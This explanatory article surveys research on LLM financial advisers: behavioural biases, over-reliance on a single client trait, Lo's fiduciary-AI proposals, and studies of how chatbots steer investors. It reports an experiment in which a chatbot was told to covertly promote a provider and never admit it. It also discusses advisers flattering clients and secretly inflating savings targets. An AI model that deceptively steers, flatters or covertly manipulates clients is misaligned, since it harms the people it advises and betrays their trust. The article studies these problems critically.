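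For gambles, the team used prospect theory, a standard account of how people treat gains and losses:

*value of a gain = (gain)^α*

*value of a loss = −λ × (loss)^β*

Here *λ* measures loss aversion. If *λ* is 2 and the two exponents are 1, losing $100 hurts as much as winning $200 pleases. The exponents determine how quickly people become less sensitive to each extra dollar as gains or losses grow. Another formula accounts for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities.

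The models had to pass a basic competence test before their choices counted. Six of the nine passed for a bargaining game, three for the waiting game and two, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, for the gambles. Those two were less averse to risk over gains than people are, which brought them closer to the rational agent, but GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities of losses more than people do. In the bargaining game, models generally accepted low offers that people tend to reject, as the rational agent would, yet were at least as generous as people when making offers. So the same model could be more rational than a person in one game and less rational in another.

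Instructions did not fix this reliably. Telling GPT-4 to be risk-averse barely changed its choices over gains and had unexpected effects on its choices over losses. One worked example shifted its behavior, but with two examples it confused gains with losses. When the team asked GPT-4 for advice for people of different ages, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to teenagers, although older people have less time to recover from a loss. All nine models are now obsolete, so their particular biases are only of historical interest.

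A more basic limit is that the games measured only the model's own choices, while Lo's program requires predicting what clients will do. A model's own biases don't show whether it understands a client's. A perfectly rational adviser could still predict that a client will panic, and an adviser with a strong aversion to losses might give everyone timid advice without knowing which clients are about to sell.

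Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed that a model's choices can diverge from its own estimates. Models chose repeatedly between a bond paying $3 and a stock that gained or lost $10. A good stock won three times in four and a bad one lost three times in four, so the stock earned more than the bond on average only if it had more than an 80 percent chance of being good. Before each choice, the models saw an unrelated picture and described what it brought to mind. They chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after cheerful pictures than after gloomy ones, but their estimates of the chance that the stock was good hardly changed. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 series. If a client's gloomy messages have the same effect, her mood could sway an AI adviser that is supposed to counter it.

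Role-play comes closer to testing whether a language model can represent someone else. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three older models a brokerage questionnaire that includes a question about how the investor would react to a loss. The models averaged risk scores of about 10 when told to answer as a risk-averse person, and 34 to 39 when told to answer as a risk-seeking one. Scores also rose with the imagined person's wealth and fell with age. These patterns are plausible stereotypes, but Cho and colleagues did not compare them with the answers or trades of real investors.

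### Heuristic collapse

A model can mention every trait in a client's profile and still base its advice on only one. Ross and Lo (2026) call this heuristic collapse in *One Size Fits None*. To test for it, they generated 1,000 synthetic clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, number of dependents, investment timeline, stated risk tolerance and other traits. They kept the main numerical traits almost uncorrelated so that they could separate, for example, the effect of age from that of income.

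Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions, Mini and Nano) then built a portfolio for every client from a menu of 20 products, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Each model did this once without tools and once with instructions to search the web for interest rates, market performance and economic conditions.

To find out what drove the choices, Ross and Lo trained surrogate models, simpler statistical programs that predict the LLM's allocation from the client's profile. For GPT-4o's allocations to equities (stocks), the surrogate explained 88.2 percent of the variation, so it was a fair stand-in. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the surrogate's predictions, scaled these shares to add up to 1, and combined them into a measure of feature concentration:

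*FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²*

Each *s* is one feature's share, and *k* is the number of features. Ten equally important features would give 0.1, and a single feature that decided everything would give 1. For GPT-4o's equities, risk tolerance had a share of 88.2 percent (coincidentally the same as the surrogate's fit). Squaring that share gives 0.778 of the reported total of 0.780, so the other features together added about 0.002.

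GPT-5.4 did better. Risk tolerance had a 55.3 percent share for equities, which contributes 0.306 to the total when squared. Even if one other feature had taken all the rest, the total could not have exceeded 0.51. For cash and savings, the most important feature was the client's liquid assets, which a sensible adviser would also look at. Model size may help less than these two models suggest, since risk tolerance's share for equities was only slightly lower in GPT-5.4 Mini, at 53.5 percent.

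The measure can overstate how much a model depends on one feature. In tree-based surrogates, a feature's importance reflects how much variance it explains, and variance grows with the square of an effect. If a model recommends 60 percentage points more in stocks to the boldest clients than to the most cautious, and 20 points more to the youngest than to the oldest, risk tolerance would get roughly 90 percent of the weight, even though a 20-point difference by age is large. A share of 88 percent therefore shows that one feature dominates, but the others may still matter. Ross and Lo also have no score for human advisers, and they don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone. They argue that no suitable rule should depend almost entirely on one input.

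Web search cut GPT-4o's concentration by 65 percent for cash and savings. For equities, Ross and Lo report a 16 percent increase, but this is probably meant to be a decrease, because they also report that the share of risk tolerance fell from 88.2 to 80.8 percent, which would reduce concentration by about 16 percent. In GPT-5.4, the share fell only from 55.3 to 51.1 percent. Search spread portfolios across more kinds of assets, but it made the GPT-5.4 family's portfolios more alike across clients.

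Variety in a model's portfolios is a poor sign of understanding on its own, though. Without search, GPT-4o's portfolios differed more between clients than those of any other model in the test, even though one answer largely determined its allocation to stocks.

### Willingness and capacity

This matters because suitability depends on both a client's willingness to take risk and her capacity to bear it, which is how much she can afford to lose given her income, savings, debts and the date she needs the money. Suppose a 63-year-old has $200,000, calls herself an aggressive investor and must pay $150,000 for a house in two years. If she puts 90 percent in stocks and they fall by 40 percent, she has $128,000 left and can't buy the house. A 30-year-old who gives the same answer but has no such bill could wait for a recovery.

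Investors' stated willingness to take risk is also unreliable. Ross and Lo point out that investors tend to overstate their risk tolerance in rising markets and understate it after losses. An adviser that follows a client's latest answer would therefore recommend more stocks after a boom and fewer after a crash, the mistake that artificial stupidity should counter.

Their study didn't directly test whether language models understand the client. Each client gave one answer, the models replied once, and the study didn't measure emotion. Some of the synthetic clients were also unlikely people, because income and savings varied independently. OpenAI has since replaced the whole GPT-5.4 family.

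### Newer models and a second question

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models from five companies, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on profiles of 800 real American households. One person in each household had answered the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009. In the wider survey, 41 percent of people chose a different answer the second time. The average answer hardly moved despite the financial crisis between the two interviews, so people did not all become more cautious.

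The team described the same household to each model twice, changing only the household's answer about risk. This changed the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points. Repeating an identical prompt changed it by at most 4.2 points, so the models were responding to the answer rather than varying at random.

Some response is right, because people do change their minds. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard correction for unreliable answers:

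*weight on the answer = (reliability − share predictable from other facts) ÷ (1 − share predictable from other facts)*

The two answers had a correlation of 0.47, which the team took as the reliability, and facts such as age and income predicted 21 percent of the variation. The weight is then 0.26 ÷ 0.79, or 0.33, so a one-level change in the answer should shift the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude by a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. That multiple is less certain than the raw swings because it depends on the assumptions that every change of answer is noise and that a model's advice after being told the answer is very reliable shows how it would adjust a portfolio to the client's actual attitude. Even with a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than the team has seen for any single question, six of the models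 would overreact by 30 to 50 percent.

The newer models took some account of capacity. When clients gave the boldest answer, the models recommended about 85 percent in stocks to those under 40 and 55 percent to those aged 60 or over. Wealth made little difference to how steeply the recommended share of stocks rose with bolder answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any client who gave the most cautious answer, whatever her age or wealth. That respects her wishes, but it is a serious step to take based on one answer.

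Warning the models that such answers are unreliable reduced the swings for most of them. But it also raised the average share of stocks they recommended to clients who had refused all risk from 4 percent to 22 percent. The warning gives the models no way to distinguish a client who ticked the wrong box from one who meant her answer.

An adviser can find out whether a changed answer is a mistake by asking the client. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, a one-level change in the client's answer moved the models' advice by 33.5 points when they replied immediately. When the adviser first asked about the change and the client said she had chosen the wrong option, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. When she confirmed the change, the advice moved slightly more than it had without the question. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so most of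 the benefit came from the extra information rather than the conversation.

This is close to what Lo and Ross meant by humility, except that the researchers wrote the question and supplied a clear reply. They did not test whether the models would ask without being prompted. In the Harvard Griffin GSAS interview, Lo advises users to ask the LLM what information it is missing, which leaves the client to start the process. A clarifying question also can't show whether a panicked client's wishes will last. A woman who is frightened the week after a crash will sincerely confirm that she wants no risk, but she may feel differently in a year.

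A better test would follow clients through a crash and its aftermath, and Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *ShiJianBench*. They built artificial investors out of LLM components. Separate components represent worry about losses, the pursuit of gains and the tendency to follow the crowd, and another makes the final decision. Each investor has changing levels of trust, emotion and perceived risk, which the adviser can't see. The simulation runs through the real history of about 2,000 Chinese funds from 2021 to 2026, once with an adviser and once without, so the team can compare the same investor's behavior in each case.

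The best LLM advisers gave much more personalized replies than rule-based advisers, but investors' results did not improve in proportion. Gong and colleagues conclude that a good reply is not the same as an effective intervention.

Their simulator is also the closest of these projects to artificial stupidity. The team adjusted it to match 7,199 real users on portfolio risk and on how they bought and sold as markets moved. The simulator's weak point is emotion, because the team had no such record of what those users felt. An adviser that learned to calm the simulated investors might only have learned how the language models playing them tend to respond.

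## Steering clients toward their own interests

Suppose a client has $240,000 in stocks and $160,000 in bonds. Stocks fall by 25 percent, bonds hold their value, and she asks her adviser to sell all her stocks. She has lost $60,000, or 15 percent of her savings. Her remaining $180,000 in stocks would have to rise by a third to make up the loss.

An obedient adviser sells, which protects her if stocks keep falling. But if they recover while she is out of the market, she ends up with $340,000 instead of $400,000. Another adviser lectures her that markets have recovered before and that selling now would reflect a bias. That may be true, but she can still sell everything herself, and the adviser won't learn by lecturing her that she lost her job last week.

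A better adviser first asks whether anything besides prices has changed, such as her job, her health or the date she needs the money. If nothing has, it might suggest waiting a week, or selling $60,000 of stocks instead of $180,000. The smaller sale would leave 35 percent of her money in stocks. If stocks fell another 25 percent, she would lose $30,000, compared with $45,000 if she had sold nothing. If they rose by a third, she would gain $40,000 instead of $60,000.

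Before she sells, the adviser would also get her to agree to a rule for buying back, such as moving $10,000 into stocks each month for six months. This matters because many households in Lo's brokerage data sold everything and still had not bought back when the records ended. A schedule of dates is safer than a target price, which the market might never reach.

Sometimes she should sell. If she has to pay $200,000 for a house next year, her bonds fall $40,000 short, so she should sell at least that much in stocks. If she has lost her job and spends $60,000 a year, the bonds would last more than two and a half years, so she can probably leave the stocks alone. Selling everything makes sense if she will soon need nearly all her savings, or if she still can't accept losses of this size once she has calmed down. An adviser prone to heuristic collapse would rely on her stated fear and treat all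 these cases alike.

### Why steering needs loyalty

By the end of that conversation, the client has revealed what frightens her and how much money she is ready to move. The adviser could then recommend an annuity, an insurance contract that pays a guaranteed income, and sound just as sympathetic as if it were giving good advice. If the seller earns a 6 percent commission, moving the whole $180,000 would bring in $10,800.

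Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured how far a chatbot can push people in either direction. Participants set up a savings plan with six equal contributions and chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same imaginary index. One provider charged a small commission on each contribution and took 9 percent of the final sum. The other charged three times the commission but took only 3 percent at the end. For each contribution:

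*final value = (contribution − commission) × (1 − final fee) × market growth*

Market growth is the same for both providers, so which one is better for a given contribution doesn't depend on how the index performs. With invented commissions of $1 and $3, a $20 contribution is worth $17.29 with the first provider and $16.49 with the second, before growth. A $100 contribution is worth $90.09 with the first and $94.09 with the second. The second provider is better for contributions above about $33.

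Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot was told to subtly promote a randomly chosen provider and never admit it. Without advice, 64 percent of people chose the better provider. The share rose to 87 percent when the chatbot promoted the better one and fell to 34 percent when it promoted the worse one. When asked neutrally, the underlying model, GPT-5 mini, picked the better provider in 99 percent of 1,000 test runs.

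Disclosure did not help investors in another version of the experiment. They knew that the chatbot came from a bank that would profit from their choice, but only 35 percent chose correctly when it promoted the worse provider. When human advisers worked for a commission, 49 percent of their clients chose correctly. The funds were imaginary and most investors sent the chatbot only one message, so people with their life savings at stake might resist more. But the experiment also didn't include anyone who had just lost $60,000, who might be easier to steer.

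In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), Herweg concludes that transparency is not enough. He thinks providers should have to align AI advice with customers' interests, monitor it and audit it.

### Lo's fiduciary adviser

Lo wants to build the duty into the software. Woods reports that Lo plans to train a model on all US laws, regulations and court cases involving financial ethics, which he calls "a fossil record" of the ways bad actors have tried to exploit clients. Lo hopes the model will learn from this material what not to do.

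Lo and Ross set out a wider research agenda in *My Co-Pilot, My Friend* (2026). Its abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026), lists normative frameworks, compliance modules and "regulatory co-design" as ways to put the duties of care and loyalty into practice. A compliance module could, for example, hold back the annuity recommendation until the system had compared it with cheaper ways of securing an income. Co-design presumably means developers and regulators would work out the standards together.

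Training on court cases should help a model recognize known abuses, but it would not make the model loyal. The Bayreuth chatbot's underlying model could identify the better fund, yet the chatbot still promoted the worse one when instructed to. A model trained on fraud cases might even follow bad instructions more skillfully. Court records probably also contain many more cases of cheated clients than of clients who stayed in cash for years because of timid advice, so a model may learn more from them about loyalty than about good judgment.

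Whose interests an AI adviser serves depends a lot on who writes its instructions. Lo told Woods that a brokerage could instruct its model to favor products that pay commissions, and that large commercial models may have their own constraints that conflict with a client's interests. He plans to release his adviser free to the public, which would remove the commission from his own version, but if other firms could adapt it, they could add their own instructions.

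Lo told CNBC that AI already has the knowledge to replace human advisers but lacks their fiduciary duty and can't suffer for its mistakes as they can, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*. He said the principle of putting the client first has "no teeth" without such consequences.

Software can't pay a fine, so the penalty has to fall on a person or a company. Sebastian Benthall, a research fellow at New York University School of Law, calls the question of who is responsible "really unresolved." In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks would put the duty on the company that deploys the system, limited to the role the system took on, and would not let the company disclaim that duty in its terms of service. On this view, a firm that markets a retirement adviser would owe its users more than a firm whose general chatbot some people use for retirement advice.

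The penalty also has to be large enough to deter firms. If a firm has a 1 in 20 chance of getting caught, a $10,800 commission remains profitable on average unless the penalty exceeds $216,000. But bias may be easier to detect in software than in a human adviser. An auditor can describe the same client to the software many times, changing only which product pays the commission, and see whether the recommendation changes.

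American law has not moved toward Lo's standard. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 proposals on advisers' use of predictive technology are no longer under consideration, according to ImpactAlpha's *Fiduciary duty in the age of AI*, so the existing rules for investment advisers remain in place. A separate Labor Department rule, which covered advice on moving money out of workplace retirement plans, failed after the Trump administration stopped defending it in court, according to IBTimes UK. Some human advisers aren't fiduciaries either, since the obligation depends on whether someone is an investment adviser, a stockbroker or an insurance agent. Lo would therefore hold AI advisers to a higher standard than the law now sets for many people who sell financial products.

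In InvestmentNews' *MIT’s Andrew Lo sees AI ready to run your money* (2025), Lo predicted that within five years LLMs would be technically capable of making investment decisions for clients. But in June 2026, he told Woods that letting AI agents invest independently would still be "a bad mistake at this time." He advises people to use current models to map out their options and prepare to talk to a human adviser.

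### Who decides what is good for her

An adviser that earns no commission can still steer a client badly. Suppose a client should save 10 percent of her income, but the adviser predicts that she will manage only two-thirds of any target, so it tells her to save 15 percent, expecting her to end up at 10. If she follows the advice exactly, she saves 5 percent more of her income each year than she should, without knowing why.

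Lo's program could easily lead to this kind of paternalism, because an adviser that can forecast a client's errors can secretly adjust its advice to offset them. An honest adviser would instead tell her that she needs to save 10 percent, that many people fall short, and that she may want to aim higher. She might then ignore the margin, which would make the advice less effective. But a fiduciary should probably accept that risk, since the client can't correct a wrong prediction if she doesn't know about it.

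An adviser can also fail in the opposite way, by flattering the client. The client in the crash might ask, "Isn't it smart to get out before this gets worse?", and an adviser that aims to please would agree. In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) had 374 people make investment decisions with a search engine, an LLM chatbot or no extra source of information. People with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested, but the researchers also found that users could prompt even an unbiased chatbot to confirm what they wanted to believe. A ban on commissions would not prevent this, but the duty of care might if courts decided that an adviser can breach it by endorsing a client's bad plan.

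Neither duty determines what the client's interest is when her calm wishes and her frightened ones conflict. The best available answer may be to let her decide in advance. While markets are quiet, she could agree to a one-week delay on any sale of more than a quarter of her stocks, except in emergencies, after which she could still sell. Even when calm, she may misjudge what she can bear, but she, rather than the software company, would be setting the limits on her choices.

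### What ordinary chatbots already do

A simpler possibility is that general-purpose AI helps people a good deal without a model of their emotions, as Jordan's doubts about modeling human error would suggest. Two studies from 2026 offer some support for this.

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) examined what would happen to people who followed an LLM's advice all their lives. They had 1,000 American adults write prompts describing their finances and asking for advice on spending and investing, and kept 952 of the responses. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to as late as 89. Each year, they gave GPT-5.2 a prompt from a respondent in a similar position, with the simulated person's age, income and savings filled in. A second model turned the advice into dollar amounts, and the simulation added random pay changes, job losses and market returns before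 the next year began.

The advice was broadly sensible. Almost everyone who followed it had more than $10,000 saved by age 30, and almost everyone owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, whereas a third of the survey's respondents held no stocks. The recommended share of stocks averaged about 65 percent and declined after about age 45, consistent with life-cycle theory (the standard economic account of how to save and invest over a lifetime).

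GPT-5.2 did worse on the details. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, it advised cutting spending by a similar proportion, even when they had ample savings. It recommended building an emergency fund but did not have people use it. It also tended to direct new savings without rebalancing existing holdings. A more structured prompt improved the spending advice but not the rebalancing.

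The advice may already contain some hidden paternalism. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated how patient a person would have to be to choose such high savings willingly. They got a discount factor of 1.034, which means valuing well-being next year 3.4 percent more than the same well-being now, whereas most people value it less. The team suggests, as one possible interpretation, that the model might recommend high savings because people undershoot their targets. A stereotype can also distort a client's advice, even when nobody earns a commission. GPT-5.2 recommended more stocks when the team labeled an otherwise identical prompt as coming from a man.

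The simulated markets had bad years, but the simulated people followed the advice by design and could not panic, so the simulations don't test whether real clients would follow it in a crash. When prompts mentioned economic conditions, usually worries about inflation or recession, GPT-5.2 lowered the recommended share of stocks by about 2 percentage points. For the client with $340,000 left, that would mean selling about $6,800 of stocks, far less than the $180,000 she wants to sell.

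Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, presents evidence that AI advice influences real investors. She used data from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, and linked investors' questions to their later trades. Investors began using the assistant at different times, so she could compare how purchases changed between those who had started using it and those who had not.

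Adopting the assistant raised the share of new purchases going to index funds rather than individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points, from about 33 percent to about 41 percent. It also cut investors' "return loss" (the expected return they give up by diversifying poorly, given the risk they take) by 0.43 percentage points a year, or about $1,720 a year on a $400,000 portfolio. Investors with the least diversified portfolios gained 1.01 percentage points.

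People may take up an assistant just when they have decided to invest more carefully, which would make it look more effective than it is. In *Your Portfolio on AI*, Arpit Gupta (2026), Baldinger's supervisor, describes a second test that makes this explanation less likely. The platform rewrote the assistant's standing instructions in December 2025 to encourage recommendations of specific securities, then reversed the change in January. Explicit recommendations to buy rose from 18 to 33 percent of answers and then fell to 6 percent. The share of purchases going to funds rose by 8 points and then fell by 8. The episode is also a warning about loyalty, because a few lines of instructions that clients don't normally see changed what they bought. The December change shifted purchases toward diversified funds, but a less scrupulous company could use such instructions to promote its own products.

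Users asked about buying a fund in only 3.5 percent of their prompts, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18 percent of its answers, so it was not simply flattering them. Investors were more likely to follow answers that used details of their portfolios, while other personal information had no detectable effect. That counts somewhat against Lo's emphasis on knowing the whole person, at least for ordinary purchases. Frightened clients might respond differently. Baldinger's main estimates concern what people buy, not whether they sell everything in a crash, but her data could help answer that question too, since they record both what investors say to the assistant and what they sell.

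Steering many people with one model also risks concentrating their investments. A single Vanguard fund received 54 percent of the assistant's recommendations, according to Gupta. Ross, So and colleagues, including Lo, found in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) that more capable models made more similar trading decisions. This kept simulated prices close to their true value when information was accurate but drove them far from it when every model read the same misleading commentary.

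### What clients will admit to a machine

Mezzi's assistant could see investors' accounts, but an adviser can learn some things only if the client admits them. MIT Sloan's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes a 2026 study by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. People consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI, but those who felt ashamed, for example about frivolous credit card debt, were more likely to prefer AI even when they thought a person would do the job better. According to So, they fear being judged by a person and don't expect a model to judge them.

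This gives Lo's adviser an advantage that doesn't depend on how well it models emotion. Someone who sold everything in a crash and is embarrassed to have missed the recovery might ask a chatbot how to get back in long before he would ask a person. The study is about which adviser people prefer, so it doesn't show that they make better decisions afterward. The article suggests that companies can win users' trust by presenting AI as a safe, judgment-free tool, but a company can store what an ashamed client confides and use it to sell to him later.
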